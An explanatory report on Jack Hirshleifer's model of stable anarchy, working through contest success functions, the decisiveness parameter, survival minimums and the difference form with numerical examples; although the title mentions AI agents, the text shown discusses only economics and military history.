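# When anarchy is stable and when it collapses into one dominant power: Hirshleifer's conditions and their application to AI agents

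## Armed actors without a ruler

In the economics of conflict, anarchy is a system in which actors can seize and defend resources with no authority above them. Political philosophers had long asked what people would do without a government. Economists treated this as a question of incentives, asking how much each actor spends on arms, what that spending wins, and whether the resulting division of resources lasts. Much of the later work builds on that of Jack Hirshleifer (1925–2005), an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), he argued that anarchy can be orderly but is fragile, and tried to state the conditions under which it lasts.

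Hirshleifer (2009), in *Anarchy and its breakdown*, the book-chapter version of the same paper, compares five cases: states struggling for control of the globe's resources, gang warfare in Prohibition-era Chicago, miners against claim jumpers in the California gold rush, animals holding territories, and male elephant seals fighting for sole access to a group of females. No authority above these contestants settles who owns what. Chicago had police and judges, but no judge would uphold one bootlegger's title to a district against another's, so the gangs had to divide the liquor trade themselves. The cases differ in nearly everything else, including whether the fighters can reason. Yet in all of them contestants may settle into a pattern, with borders or territories that hold for a season or for generations. When can such a pattern last, and what replaces it when it fails?

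### Anarchy, amorphy and hierarchy

Rubinchik-Pessach and Samaniego (2003), in *Anarchy and Demand for the State in a Trade Environment*, quote Hirshleifer's fuller 1995 definition of anarchy, in which contenders struggle to conquer and defend durable resources "without effective regulation by ...". The resources have to be durable because there is little reason to defend something that will soon be gone. Regulation has to be effective to end anarchy, so laws that nobody enforces are not enough. Powell and Stringham (2009), in *Public choice and the economic analysis of anarchy*, accordingly count the millions of people under weak or failed states as living in anarchy for practical purposes.

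The mention of social pressures is more awkward, because treaties and customs do restrain states to some degree, yet Hirshleifer counted international relations as anarchic. He presumably thought the restraint too weak to matter. Skaperdas (2005), in *Anarchy*, instead treats a situation as anarchic as long as no outside court or police can enforce contracts and the parties must enforce them themselves, even though norms and international institutions may shape the use of force.

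Hirshleifer reserved the word "anarchy" for situations in which competitors defend resources against each other, which biologists call interference competition or resource defence. Everyday speech also uses the word for what biologists call scramble competition, in which animals compete by reaching food first and eating it. Hirshleifer proposed the term "amorphy", meaning absence of form, for this second case, in which animals or people consume resources on the move and nobody holds any. His example is the open sea, where food is so fleeting that fish do not try to defend territories. Amorphy can be quite peaceful because fighting would gain little that the winner could keep.

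In a hierarchy, by contrast, an actor or body above the contestants effectively regulates who holds what, whether it gained that position by force or by consent. Hirshleifer observed that tribes and nation-states all have some form of internal law, but their relations with one another remain mainly anarchic. The basic models handle this by treating each tribe or state as a single actor and leaving out its internal quarrels.

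Anarchy is different from disorder. Hirshleifer called it a spontaneous order, a term he took from the economist Friedrich Hayek for a regular pattern that nobody designed, such as animal territories. The term isn't praise, since an order can be regular and predictable but still wasteful.

### Producing and taking

Under anarchy, each contestant can make a living by working the resources it already holds, or by capturing more and guarding what it has. The economist Vilfredo Pareto wrote in 1906 that people put their efforts into either producing goods or appropriating goods that others have produced. Hirshleifer built a general theory on this distinction in *The Dark Side of the Force*, a 2001 collection of his papers. Production and struggle each have their own technology, as tilling land takes different techniques from capturing it. Production and exchange increase the total resources available,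 whereas conflict redistributes them and uses some up.

Fighting, in this sense, need not be violent. Hirshleifer included strikes, lawsuits and manoeuvres for promotion, and used warfare as a metaphor for them. Fighting also includes defence, so even an actor with no wish to attack anyone has to divide its effort between production and fighting if a neighbour might attack. A self-interested actor will shift effort from one to the other until an extra unit would bring the same return in either.

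The Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo, best known for his work in econometrics, put this choice into a mathematical model in 1954. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, believe he was the first economist to do so. He was studying development. According to the University of Oslo's *Main research areas*, he wanted to explain why some regions are rich and others poor while assuming that people behave in roughly the same way everywhere, and he rejected the usual explanations based on natural resources or skill. Garfinkel and Skaperdas report that he thought appropriation was part of the answer, and that this part of his work had no discernible impact.

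Economists at the Center for Study of Public Choice, who applied economic methods to politics, returned to the subject in 1972, when their colleague Winston Bush organised weekly workshops on the theory of anarchy. As Powell and Stringham recount, Bush argued that people without a state devote too many resources to preying on one another, and that once predation has settled who holds what, all of them can gain by agreeing on rules. Bush and Lawrence Mayer developed the mathematics in a 1974 paper, and Hirshleifer later singled out their idea of a "natural equilibrium" produced by rival efforts at stealing. Most of the workshop's members were pessimistic about life without government, sometimes on thin evidence. Thomas Hogarty based his case against anarchy on fighting among brown rats, the boys in the novel *Lord of the Flies*, and a prison camp in the American Civil War. The novel is fiction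 and the camp had armed guards, so neither is good evidence of how people behave without a government.

Hirshleifer's own models date from 1988, when he worked out how contestants would divide their resources between production and fighting in a conflict that never ends. In 1989 he compared formulas for turning fighting effort into success, and in his 1995 paper he examined whether the balance lasts. He felt that most economists neglected such subjects. In a 1993 address he pointed out that the words "crime", "war" and "politics" do not appear in the index of Alfred Marshall's *Principles of Economics*, the textbook that shaped the mainstream. The literature has grown a good deal since, but Skaperdas and Vaidya (2026) maintain in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* that it has had virtually no influence on how economists think about the allocation of resources.

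### What fighting effort buys

An actor cannot weigh fighting against production without some idea of what fighting will bring in. Economists express this with a contest success function, a formula that turns each side's fighting effort into its share of the prize or its chance of winning. Write F1 and F2 for the efforts of two actors, and p1 and p2 for their shares. The most common version is the ratio form:

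p1/p2 = (F1/F2)^m

The exponent m, the decisiveness parameter, determines how strongly an advantage in effort turns into an advantage in results. Suppose one side has 200 soldiers and the other has 100, all equally good. If m = 1, the prize is split two to one, and the larger army takes two thirds. If m = 2, the split is four to one, and the larger army takes 80 per cent. If m = 1/2, it takes only about 59 per cent. Skaperdas suggests that m was higher for the large armies and artillery of the Thirty Years War than for the feudal levies of medieval Europe.

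An actor that is indifferent to risk values half the prize for certain the same as an even chance of all of it, so to such an actor it makes no difference whether p is a share or a chance. The result depends only on the ratio of efforts, so 20,000 soldiers against 10,000 give the same result as 200 against 100. A side with no arms therefore loses everything to a side with any, though not under the rival difference form. The formula is an assumption about conflict. Theorists have derived it from axioms and from models of chance in battle, but in 2006 Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of such functions.

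Skaperdas combines the ratio form with the choice between producing and taking in a model of two countries that make guns and butter. The countries divide all the butter according to how many guns each has. Suppose each country has 100 units of resources, each unit makes either one gun or one unit of butter, and m = 1. If neither country arms, each can keep 100 units of butter. But either could make a single gun and take all 199 units of butter that the two would then produce. Mutual disarmament therefore cannot hold unless somebody enforces it.

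In equilibrium, each country makes 50 guns and 50 units of butter, and consumes 50 units of butter. If one country cuts its guns to 25, total butter rises to 125 units, but its share falls to a third, or about 42 units. If it instead raises its guns to 75, it gets 60 per cent of only 75 units, or 45. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no actor can gain by changing only its own choice. Both countries would be better off without guns, but neither can bring that about alone. In Skaperdas's model, a higher m always leads to more guns and less butter.

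The more productive country can also end up with less. If the numbers stay the same but the first country makes four units of butter from each unit of resources, it gives up four units of butter for each gun instead of one. In equilibrium it makes about 42 guns and its rival makes 83. It produces about 233 of the 250 units of butter but ends up with only 83, and its rival gets the rest. Skaperdas connects this result with the repeated conquest of settled, productive states by peoples from Central Asia. He also warns against taking it literally. When actors dislike risk, or the two sides produce different kinds of goods, a country with more resources tends to be more powerful.

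In Rubinchik-Pessach and Samaniego's model, people bring goods to a market, meet in pairs, and decide whether to trade or rob. With no government, each person does better by robbing whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for everyone to rob.

A Nash equilibrium concerns the choices actors make given what they hold. But Hirshleifer's contestants fight over durable resources, and they use what they win in one round to produce and fight in the next. A model of continuing anarchy therefore also needs the idea of a steady state, a division of resources that reproduces itself from one round to the next. Suppose that two actors hold 80 and 20 per cent of the land, that both always devote the same fraction of it to fighting, and that the exponent m is 1/2. The larger holder has four times the fighting effort, but the exponent reduces this to a ratio of two to one, so after one round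 the land is split 67 to 33. After the second round the split is 59 to 41, and after the third it is 54 to 46. An even split is the steady state here, because equal holdings produce equal efforts and so equal holdings again.

### What can become of an anarchy

Hirshleifer argued that anarchy lasts only if fighting effort has strongly diminishing returns and incomes stay above a survival minimum. In that steady state, the contestants go on arming and perhaps fighting, but losses don't build up from round to round enough to eliminate anyone.

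An anarchy may instead dissolve into amorphy, when resources are no longer worth the effort of defending and the contestants live on what they can find. Or one contestant may become a dominant power by gaining control of all or nearly all of the contested resources. Gordon Tullock, another member of the 1972 workshops, expected a similar outcome among people without a state, where those with a comparative advantage in force would overpower the weak and impose a government. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick described a gentler process with a similar result, in which private protection agencies compete for clients until one dominates and grows into a minimal state.

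The contestants may also agree to set up an authority over themselves. James Buchanan, a colleague of Bush and Tullock, thought that people would contract to create a state because none of them could otherwise commit to leaving the others' property alone. An agreed authority and a dominant power are both hierarchies, and a subject might not notice much difference between them, but a dominant power can impose its terms on the rest, whereas an agreed authority requires several parties whose consent is still needed.

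## Hirshleifer's model and its two conditions

Hirshleifer's 1995 paper gives two conditions for stable anarchy: strongly diminishing returns to fighting and incomes above a survival minimum. Both can be expressed as exact limits with a few lines of algebra.

### From fighting effort to holdings

Suppose that N actors divide a fixed quantity R of some durable resource, such as farmland. Actor 1 holds a share p1 of the land, or p1R in all. It spends a fraction f1 of this holding on fighting and works the rest, so its fighting effort is

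F1 = f1 × p1 × R

Hirshleifer's own budget was slightly more general. In the version given by Hausken (2005) in *Production and conflict models versus rent-seeking models*, an actor turns its resources into productive effort E and fighting effort F, and the amount of resources needed for one unit can differ between the two. If both amounts equal 1, an actor with 120 of 200 hectares and a fighting share of 25 per cent puts 30 hectares' worth of effort into fighting and 90 into crops.

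Under the ratio form of the contest success function, the actors then divide the land in the proportion (F1/F2)^m. Putting in the expression for fighting effort gives

new p1/p2 = (f1/f2)^m × (old p1/p2)^m

R cancels out, so the size of the territory does not affect how the actors divide it. The previous division does, because an actor with more land can produce more arms from the same fighting share.

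In a steady state the new division equals the old one. Writing p1/p2 for both and collecting terms gives (p1/p2)^(1−m) = (f1/f2)^m, and therefore

p1/p2 = (f1/f2)^(m/(1−m))

For any m between 0 and 1, the exponent m/(1−m) is larger than m. Suppose m = 1/2 and two actors start with equal holdings, but one uses 40 per cent of its land for fighting and the other 10 per cent. After one round, the first actor has twice as much land as the second. It can now field eight times the second actor's fighting effort, up from four, so the next round raises the ratio of their land to 2.8, and later rounds raise it to 3.4 and 3.7. The ratio settles at 4, twice its level after one round, because land captured in each round supports more fighting in the next.

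The exponent is the sum of the series m + m² + m³ + ⋯. The first term is the direct effect of a higher fighting share, the second is the effect of land won in the first round on arms in the next, and each later term carries the effect one round further.

### Why m must be below 1

That series has a finite sum only if m is below 1. Otherwise each round's percentage gain leads to another at least as large, and the division never settles.

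The simplest case is one in which both actors always have the same fighting share. The term f1/f2 is then 1, and each round simply raises the old ratio of holdings to the power m. Suppose that one actor starts with 10 per cent more land than the other:

| Round | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.100 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1.049 | 1.10 | 1.21 |
| 2 | 1.024 | 1.10 | 1.46 |
| 3 | 1.012 | 1.10 | 2.14 |
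| 4 | 1.006 | 1.10 | 4.59 |
| 5 | 1.003 | 1.10 | 21.1 |

After five rounds, the advantage has almost disappeared with m = 0.5, but with m = 2 the larger actor holds 95 per cent of the land. One more round brings its share to 99.8 per cent. Neither actor has fought harder than the other or made a mistake, so the whole difference between them comes from the starting advantage of 52 to 48.

At exactly m = 1, the division of holdings stays where it is, but nothing restores it after a disturbance. If one actor's fighting share is 10 per cent higher than the other's, the ratio of their holdings rises by 10 per cent every round. Starting from equal holdings, it passes ten to one by the twenty-fifth round.

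When m is above 1, the steady-state formula still has a solution, but it is a tipping point, and any small departure from it grows. Take m = 2 again, with actor 1 holding 10 per cent more land, but suppose actor 2's fighting share is 5 per cent higher than actor 1's. The tipping point is now a ratio of actor 1's land to actor 2's of 1.1025. The actual ratio is 1.1, just below it, so actor 2 slowly catches up, overtakes actor 1 and ends up with everything. If actor 2's fighting share had been only 4 per cent higher, actor 1 would have won everything.

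The collapse can be slow at first. With m = 1.1 and equal fighting shares, the ratio takes twenty rounds to grow from 1.1 to about 1.9, then reaches about 75 in the next twenty. A historian who saw only the first twenty rounds might well mistake them for a balance of power with some drift.

This is why Hirshleifer requires strongly diminishing returns. Returns to fighting can diminish even when m = 1. Against a rival with 100 soldiers, a side that expands its army from 100 to 200 raises its share from 50 to 67 per cent, and the next 100 soldiers add only 8 points. That would be enough for anarchy to be stable if both sides went back to their old holdings after every fight. When they keep what they win, returns have to diminish faster, because the winner starts the next round with more to spend.

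Skaperdas and Vaidya note that models of a single contest typically set a similar limit, assuming m is no higher than 1, because this ensures an equilibrium in which each side chooses one definite level of effort instead of picking at random among several. An equilibrium may well exist above the limit in those models, whereas in Hirshleifer's steady state the limit is the point at which the balance stops correcting itself.

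### How much each actor fights

So far the fighting shares have been given. In the model each actor chooses its own so as to make its steady-state income as large as possible, taking the fighting shares of the others as fixed. Actor 1's income is what it produces on the land it does not use for fighting:

income = (1 − f1) × p1 × R

Raising f1 has two effects. A rise of 1 per cent in f1 raises the ratio of actor 1's holding to any rival's by about m/(1−m) per cent. Since the shares of all the actors must add up to one, actor 1's own share grows by only (1 − p1) times that. An actor that already holds most of the land has little left to win. Meanwhile the fraction of its land left for production shrinks by f1/(1−f1) per cent. Income is highest where the gain and the loss are equal:

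f1/(1 − f1) = (1 − p1) × m/(1 − m)

If all N actors are alike, each holds 1/N of the land, so 1 − p1 is (N−1)/N. Solving for the fighting share then gives

f = m(N − 1)/(N − m)

which is m/(2 − m) for two actors. Each of them produces on what is left, so the income of each is

(1 − m)R/(N − m)

Suppose two actors share 200 hectares, each cultivated hectare yields one unit of income, and m = 2/3. The fighting share is then one half. Each actor holds 100 hectares, uses 50 of them for fighting and cultivates the other 50, which yields 50 units of income. No land changes hands, but the actors use half of the territory's potential output to maintain this division.

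Neither actor can do better by changing only its own fighting share. If one raised its share to 60 per cent, it would hold 118 hectares but could work only 40 per cent of them, for an income of 47. If it cut its share to 40 per cent, its holding would fall to 78 hectares and its income would again be 47. The two would be better off if both fought less. At fighting shares of 25 per cent, each would have an income of 75. But either could then raise its share to 40 per cent and get 86, leaving the other with 42.

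Both results depend heavily on m. As m approaches 1, the equilibrium fighting share approaches 100 per cent for any number of actors, and income approaches zero. The waste at any given m is also greater with more actors. If four actors instead of two share the 200 hectares, with m still at 2/3, the fighting share is 60 per cent and each actor has an income of only 20. Each holds a quarter of the land instead of half, so there is more for it to take from others.

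### The survival minimum

Nothing so far requires that anyone can live on these incomes. Hirshleifer therefore added a viability minimum, y, below which an actor cannot survive. When the actors are alike, anarchy lasts only if

(1 − m)R/(N − m) ≥ y

With two actors, 200 hectares and m = 2/3, the minimum income each needs to survive can be as high as 50. In peace, 100 hectares would support both at that level, but under anarchy they need 200 because fighting uses up the other half. The gap widens quickly as m rises and fighting becomes more decisive. Two actors that each need an income of 20 could live on 40 hectares in peace. Under anarchy they need 60 hectares if m = 0.5, and 220 if m = 0.9.

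Rearranging the inequality gives the highest decisiveness at which a given number of actors can survive:

m ≤ (R − Ny)/(R − y)

The right-hand side is below 1 whenever there are at least two actors and they need some income to live on. In this symmetrical version of the model, then, as m rises, incomes always fall below the minimum before the division of land becomes unstable. If two actors share 200 hectares and need 20 each, their incomes fall to the minimum at m = 0.89. The limit of 1 is an upper bound that no real anarchy of equals could reach, but it still matters because an anarchy with m above 1 would collapse even if its members could live on nothing.

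The two failures also have different results. When m is 1 or more, holdings become more unequal until one actor has all or nearly all of the land and becomes a dominant power. When incomes fall below the minimum, identical actors all fall short together, and the formula doesn't determine which of them will go. Suppose the four actors, who each have an income of 20, need 25. If one starves or moves away, the other three can divide its land, which raises their incomes to about 29 each, and the anarchy continues with three members.

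With only two actors, the same process ends in a dominant power. If each needs 60 but has 50, and one collapses first, the survivor takes all 200 hectares and has nobody left to arm against. It wins even though m is only 2/3 and it had no advantage in battle. A short run of bad luck or slightly smaller reserves might decide which one collapses.

A third possibility is amorphy, in which both actors give up defending land. It requires that undefended land can still feed people. If farmers leave a field undefended until harvest, someone else may take the crop.

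### A balance that weakens before it breaks

Anarchies with m = 0.5 and m = 0.9 both meet the stability condition, but the one with m = 0.9 is much less robust. The table compares two-actor anarchies on 200 hectares. The second column gives the steady-state ratio of holdings if one actor's fighting share is 10 per cent higher than the other's, and the last two columns give the equilibrium for identical actors.

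| m | Ratio of holdings from a 10 per cent edge | Fighting share in equilibrium | Income of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 33% | 66.7 |
| 0.67 | 1.21 | 50% | 50.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.46 | 67% | 33.3 |
| 0.9 | 2.36 | 82% | 18.2 |
| 0.95 | 6.12 | 90% | 9.5 |

At m = 0.5, a side that devotes a 10 per cent larger share of its resources to fighting than its rival does ends up with 10 per cent more land. The same difference gives it more than twice as much land as its rival at m = 0.9, and more than six times as much at m = 0.95.

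This makes errors dangerous. Suppose one of the two actors mistakenly lets its fighting share slip until its rival's is 10 per cent higher. At m = 0.5 its income falls from 66.7 to 66.4, which it might never notice. At m = 0.9 its income falls from 18.2 to 15.3, while its rival's rises to 25.5. If an actor needs an income of 17 to survive, it easily survives this mistake at m = 0.5 but not at m = 0.9.

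A lasting advantage in equipment or terrain has an even larger effect. Skaperdas and Vaidya use a version of the ratio form that gives extra weight to the effort of a side with better military technology or more favourable geography. In a single contest between equal efforts, a side whose weight is 10 per cent higher wins 10 per cent more than its rival. If the same weights enter Hirshleifer's steady state, their ratio is raised to the power 1/(1−m). With equal fighting shares, the favoured side then holds 1.21 times as much as its rival at m = 0.5 and 2.59 times as much at m = 0.9.

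The balance also recovers more slowly from a shock as m rises. If a flood or a lost battle leaves one actor with 10 per cent more land than the other, the gap roughly halves every round at m = 0.5, but takes between six and seven rounds to halve at m = 0.9. During that time the smaller actor lives closer to the minimum, and it may suffer a second shock before it has recovered from the first.

Real contestants are never exactly alike and seldom devote exactly the right share of their resources to fighting, so anarchy can survive ordinary errors and misfortunes only if m is well below 1. How far below depends on how large the errors are and how close the actors live to subsistence, both of which the model takes as given.

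### Why other models have a different threshold

The limit of m = 1 applies to a contest in which the winner can use its gains in the next fight. Hirshleifer's earlier model, from 1988, lacks this feature. Caruso works through a version with m = 1 in *An Introduction to the Economics of Conflict*. Two actors with fixed resources put their whole output into a common pool and divide it according to fighting effort. If they start with 120 and 80 units, each spends 50 on fighting. The pool then holds 100 units, and each takes 50.

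Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power. The poorer side has less to lose by neglecting production and more to gain from the other's output, so it devotes a larger fraction of its resources to fighting. The two sides end up with equal incomes only if the richer side has no more than three times the poorer side's resources. If the richer side has 180 units and the poorer side has 20, the poorer side puts all 20 into fighting and the richer side puts in about 43. The richer side's income is then about 94 and the poorer side's about 43, a much smaller gap than the nine-to-one difference in resources.

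In the 1988 model, m = 1 causes no collapse and even seems to favour the weak, because the actors fight only over output. Whatever the outcome, they have 120 and 80 units again the next time, so neither can use a victory to prepare for another. In the 1995 model they fight over the land itself, and whoever loses some of it has less to fight with afterwards.

Hausken's 2005 model also has fixed resources and a common pool, and allows any number of actors and any m. As m rises, fighting increases towards a ceiling and income falls towards zero, with no sudden break. For two actors with 100 units each, income is divided equally at every m, and the model's equations give each actor 60 at m = 2/3, 50 at m = 1 and 33 at m = 2.

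A different limit applies to the contests that Gordon Tullock analysed in 1980, in which contestants compete for a prize of fixed value that none of them has produced, such as a government licence. Eggert, Itaya and Mino (2010), in *A Dynamic Model of Conflict and Appropriation*, note that Tullock required the decisiveness parameter m to be below n/(n − 1), where n is the number of contestants, while Hirshleifer required it to be below 1. Tullock's limit is 2 for two contestants and about 1.1 for ten. If m were higher and all contestants made the same effort, each would spend more than its expected winnings and would do better to stay out.

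These differences help interpret a puzzling remark in *The stability of anarchy and breakdown of production* (Hausken, 2006) that production and fighting break down in Hirshleifer's 1995 model when decisiveness is "above a certain value (above one)". The phrase may mean that breakdown occurs at any value above one. If it means that the threshold itself is higher than one, it does not fit the steady state derived above, in which holdings already fail to correct themselves at m = 1, but it would suit a single contest with fixed resources much better.

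### What the model leaves out

Hirshleifer's actors compare steady states, meaning what they would earn in the long run from a given fighting share, and ignore the time it would take to get there. Eggert and colleagues describe this approach as repeating a one-shot game until it converges. They also quote an objection from Maxwell and Reuveny, who published their own model of two groups with changing populations in 2005. Maxwell and Reuveny called Hirshleifer's approach "not fully dynamic" because time is not a variable in it and he did not derive stability by the usual methods.

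The objection is fair but less damaging than it seems. As long as the fighting shares stay constant, the rule that links each round's holdings to the last is an equation of motion, and the limit on m follows directly from it. However, the model doesn't describe how actors would change their fighting shares as their holdings grew or shrank.

How far ahead the actors look also affects how much they fight. Suppose the two actors with 100 hectares each and m = 2/3 count only the land they will gain in the current round and then farm. Each would put 25 per cent of its land into fighting and have an income of 75. When they consider the long run, each puts 50 per cent into fighting and has an income of only 50, because they know that land won now will help them win more later, and each has to guard against the other doing the same. Eggert and colleagues report a similar effect in a two-period model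 that Skaperdas and Constantinos Syropoulos published in 1996. In that model, the rivals put more effort into appropriation because a larger share today meant more resources tomorrow.

In Eggert and colleagues' own model, by contrast, more patient actors fight less. Each actor divides its time between adding to a common stock and seizing it, and patience makes actors care more about the stock's size. But no actor can take away another's time, so winning one fight brings no advantage in the next. The result therefore does not show that patience would make Hirshleifer's anarchy safer.

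The model also assumes that the contestants divide the land in proportion to their success. Many models of a single contest treat a share of the prize and a chance of winning all of it as interchangeable, but the difference matters for whether anarchy survives. If the winner of a battle took all the land, there would be one owner after the first round, so no m, however low, could preserve a balance.

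Fighting in the model also destroys nothing. It uses up effort that could have gone into production but leaves the land undamaged. If each round of fighting instead ruined 5 per cent of the land, the ratio of holdings would stay the same, because R cancels out of it, but incomes would shrink along with R. Two actors with incomes of 50 and a survival minimum of 30 would fall below that minimum in the tenth round. Destruction can therefore make an anarchy unstable by pushing incomes below the survival minimum, even when fighting is too indecisive for either side to win.

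Hirshleifer's model treats each contestant as a single actor, with no members who might shirk, desert or rebel. Hausken's 2006 paper drops this assumption and finds that groups whose members free-ride on one another's fighting can remain in balance even when m is above 1. The choice of the ratio form also affects the results. Papazyan (2025), in *The Economics of Power Consolidation*, uses the difference form and lets actors accumulate power across generations. In that model, equality can last in small societies but becomes unstable once the population is large enough.

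Finally, Hirshleifer assumed that the contestants cannot make a binding peace. He acknowledged in a footnote that all of them could gain from one, but added that under anarchy "there is no superior authority to enforce any such agreement". The economist Kevin Dowd objected to this assumption in *Anarchy, Warfare, and Social Order* (1997). He accepted that a violent anarchy tends to be fragile, but argued that the losses from fighting give people a reason to agree on rules and appoint arbitrators, and that they can enforce the verdicts themselves. An offender might forfeit a bond posted in advance, or others might refuse to deal with him.

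Dowd's main example is the Law Merchant, the commercial customs that medieval traders used to settle disputes. A trader named John of Homing sold a load of herring that turned out to be mixed with sticklebacks and rotten fish. He paid the difference in value because other merchants would otherwise have stopped trading with him. Dowd also cites the American West of the late nineteenth century, where private agencies protected property and, according to the account he relies on, soon found warfare a costly way to settle disputes.

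This disagreement is partly about the definition of anarchy. Hirshleifer's fuller definition excludes situations that social pressure regulates effectively, and the threat of ruin for a dishonest fishmonger is very effective social pressure. Dowd still has a point, whatever the definition, because a violent anarchy might turn into a peaceful order without a ruler, and Hirshleifer considered only amorphy and rule from above. It is harder to say whether such an order could last among Hirshleifer's contestants. John of Homing needed customers and would have lost his living if they had excluded him. But an actor that can seize its neighbours' land may not need their business, and if m is high, each successful seizure leaves the neighbours less able to punish the next one.

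## How decisive fighting is

Hirshleifer's anarchy can last only if the decisiveness parameter, m, which measures how closely success follows fighting effort as opposed to luck, is low enough. *Contest functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2013) describes a model in which each side's performance is its effort multiplied by a random factor, and the better performance wins. In a battle, the random factor might stand for weather or confusion. If the random factors follow an inverse exponential distribution, the chances of winning take exactly the ratio form, and a higher m means that the random factors vary less. At m = 0, effort makes no difference. At m = 4, a side with half its rival's effort wins only one time in 17. As m grows without limit, the side with the larger effort becomes certain to win.

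### Destruction, defence and decisiveness

Deadlier weapons do not by themselves raise m. Suppose both sides acquire guns that make every soldier ten times as lethal. Both efforts grow tenfold, so their ratio and each side's chance of winning stay the same. More people die, but the war is no more decisive. On the Western Front in the First World War, artillery and machine guns killed on an enormous scale while the front line hardly moved for years. A new weapon may change m, but only if it changes how much superior force improves a side's chance of winning.

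An advantage of defence over attack is a separate matter too. It enters the ratio form as extra weight on one side's effort, like an edge in equipment or terrain. *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power*, a set of lecture notes, writes this weight as λ:

p1/p2 = λ(F1/F2)^m

Suppose that a garrison behind walls can hold its own against three times its number. The attackers then need a superiority of three to one for an even chance, whatever the value of m. But m determines how fast the odds change on either side of that point, as the attackers' chances of winning show:

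| Attackers per defender | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 31% | 4% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 57% | 64% | 91% |

With m = 8, the fortress combines a strong defence with very decisive fighting. Cattle raiding could favour the attacker even though fighting is indecisive. Raiders who come at night may usually get away with some animals, but even a much larger group may never take the whole herd.

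Fortifications often favour the defender and also make numbers less useful, because most of the besiegers have to wait while a few fight at the breach. On open ground, a larger army can bring its extra soldiers into action, outflank the enemy and pursue a beaten force, so a modest advantage in numbers may bring complete victory. Some scholars of international relations speak of "offence dominance" when small changes in resources greatly change the military odds. In this report's terms, that is high decisiveness, which need not favour the attacker.

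### When the difference in effort counts

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared the ratio form with a difference form, in which success depends on the size of the lead:

p1/p2 = exp(k(F1 − F2))

Here k replaces m. If k = 0.04, a force of 20 has a 60 per cent chance of beating one of 10, and a force of 200 has a 98 per cent chance of beating one of 100. An unarmed side still has a 12 per cent chance, or share, against a force of 50.

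One of Hirshleifer's three reasons for wanting an alternative to the ratio form was that he thought its returns to effort began to diminish too early. If m is 1 or less, each extra soldier adds less to the chance of winning than the one before. If m is above 1, returns increase at first, but only until the side's chance of winning reaches (m − 1)/2m. That is 25 per cent at m = 2 and 33 per cent at m = 3, so returns are already falling before the two armies are level. Hirshleifer thought this contrary to military experience, in which an army gains most as it goes from slightly smaller than the enemy to slightly larger. He cited T. N. Dupuy's study of combat between Allied and German forces in the Second World War, which found that the turning point was generally close to equality. Dupuy attributed the small difference to the greater effectiveness of German units.

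*A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* (Ewerhart, 2021) proved that no smooth formula that depends only on the ratio of forces and treats both sides alike can have its turning point at equality. In such a formula, the effect of adding soldiers depends on the percentage by which the army grows, and one more soldier is a smaller percentage of a large army than of a small one. The difference form has its turning point exactly at equal forces.

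Hirshleifer's second reason was that the ratio form rules out both peace and submission as equilibria. Peace fails because a single weapon would win everything, as with mutual disarmament in the guns-and-butter model. Submission fails because the only armed side will want to shrink its army almost to nothing, since any army beats none, and its rival can then win by raising a tiny army. Yet rivals sometimes leave each other in peace, and countries sometimes surrender without a fight.

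Losers in real conflicts often keep something. Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suitable for nearly ideal conditions, with a uniform battlefield, full information and weapons that never lose their effectiveness. The difference form fits better where the weaker side has refuges, where information is poor, and where the victor grows tired or distracted. Even if nobody resists, a conqueror has to find the spoils and carry them off, and at some point searching takes more effort than the remaining spoils are worth. A country may surrender even to an enemy it has no hope of appeasing, because it expects to keep a little.

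His numerical examples use a simple contest in which each side's profit is the value of the prize times its chance of winning, minus its effort. Suppose k = 0.04 and the prize is worth 100 to each side. If neither is armed, the first unit of effort raises a side's chance of winning from 50 to 51 per cent. That increase is worth 1, which equals the effort spent, and each further unit adds less than 1. Neither side therefore gains by arming, and each has a profit of 50. Peace is an equilibrium as long as neither side values the prize at more than 4/k, which is 100 here. If k rose to 0.05, the limit would drop to 80 and peace would no longer be an equilibrium.

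In the second example, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The side with more at stake puts in about 66 units of effort. The other puts in none and still gets 6.7 per cent of the prize, worth 6.7 to it. It would have to put in about 66 units to get even odds, which would be worth only 50 to it. Both sides would fight under the ratio form with m = 1, with efforts of 64 and 16. The weaker side would win a fifth of the prize, worth 20 to it, but would have only 4 left after subtracting its effort.

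The difference form handles changes of scale badly. With k = 0.04, an army of 10,100 has a 98 per cent chance of beating an army of 10,000, the same chance that 200 soldiers have against 100. Ewerhart notes that several later papers modified the formula for this reason.

### A threshold that depends on total resources

In Hirshleifer's 1995 model, the total quantity of land R cancels out and the balance is stable only if m is below 1. The difference form changes both results. Suppose again that two actors spend the same fixed fraction f of their land on fighting, so that each one's effort is F = f × p × R. The formula then gives

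new p1/p2 = exp(kfR(p1 − p2))

Let d stand for the gap between the two shares, p1 − p2. Since the shares add up to 1, the equation becomes

new d = tanh(kfRd/2)

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, never exceeds 1 and is almost equal to its argument when the argument is small, so each round multiplies a small gap by about kfR/2. The gap shrinks if kfR is below 2 and grows if kfR is above 2.

With k = 0.04 and f = 25 per cent, kfR is the number of hectares divided by 100. The table shows how the land ends up divided if one actor starts with 52 per cent of it and the other with 48.

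| Total land (hectares) | kfR | Long-run division |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 50–50 |
| 180 | 1.8 | 50–50 |
| 220 | 2.2 | 75–25 |
| 300 | 3.0 | 93–7 |
| 400 | 4.0 | 98–2 |

On 100 hectares the gap halves every round. On 300 hectares it grows by about half in each of the early rounds, and after ten rounds the larger actor has 91 per cent of the land. Growth in total resources can destroy an equal balance even if weapons and habits stay the same, because the same percentage lead in land then supports a larger absolute lead in soldiers. Size also matters in Papazyan's difference-form model.

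A general rise in arming has the same effect. On 150 hectares, the equal division is stable if both actors spend 25 per cent of their land on fighting (kfR = 1.5) but unstable if both spend 40 per cent (kfR = 2.4). In the ratio form, equal fighting shares cancel out, so stability does not depend on whether both actors are lightly or heavily armed.

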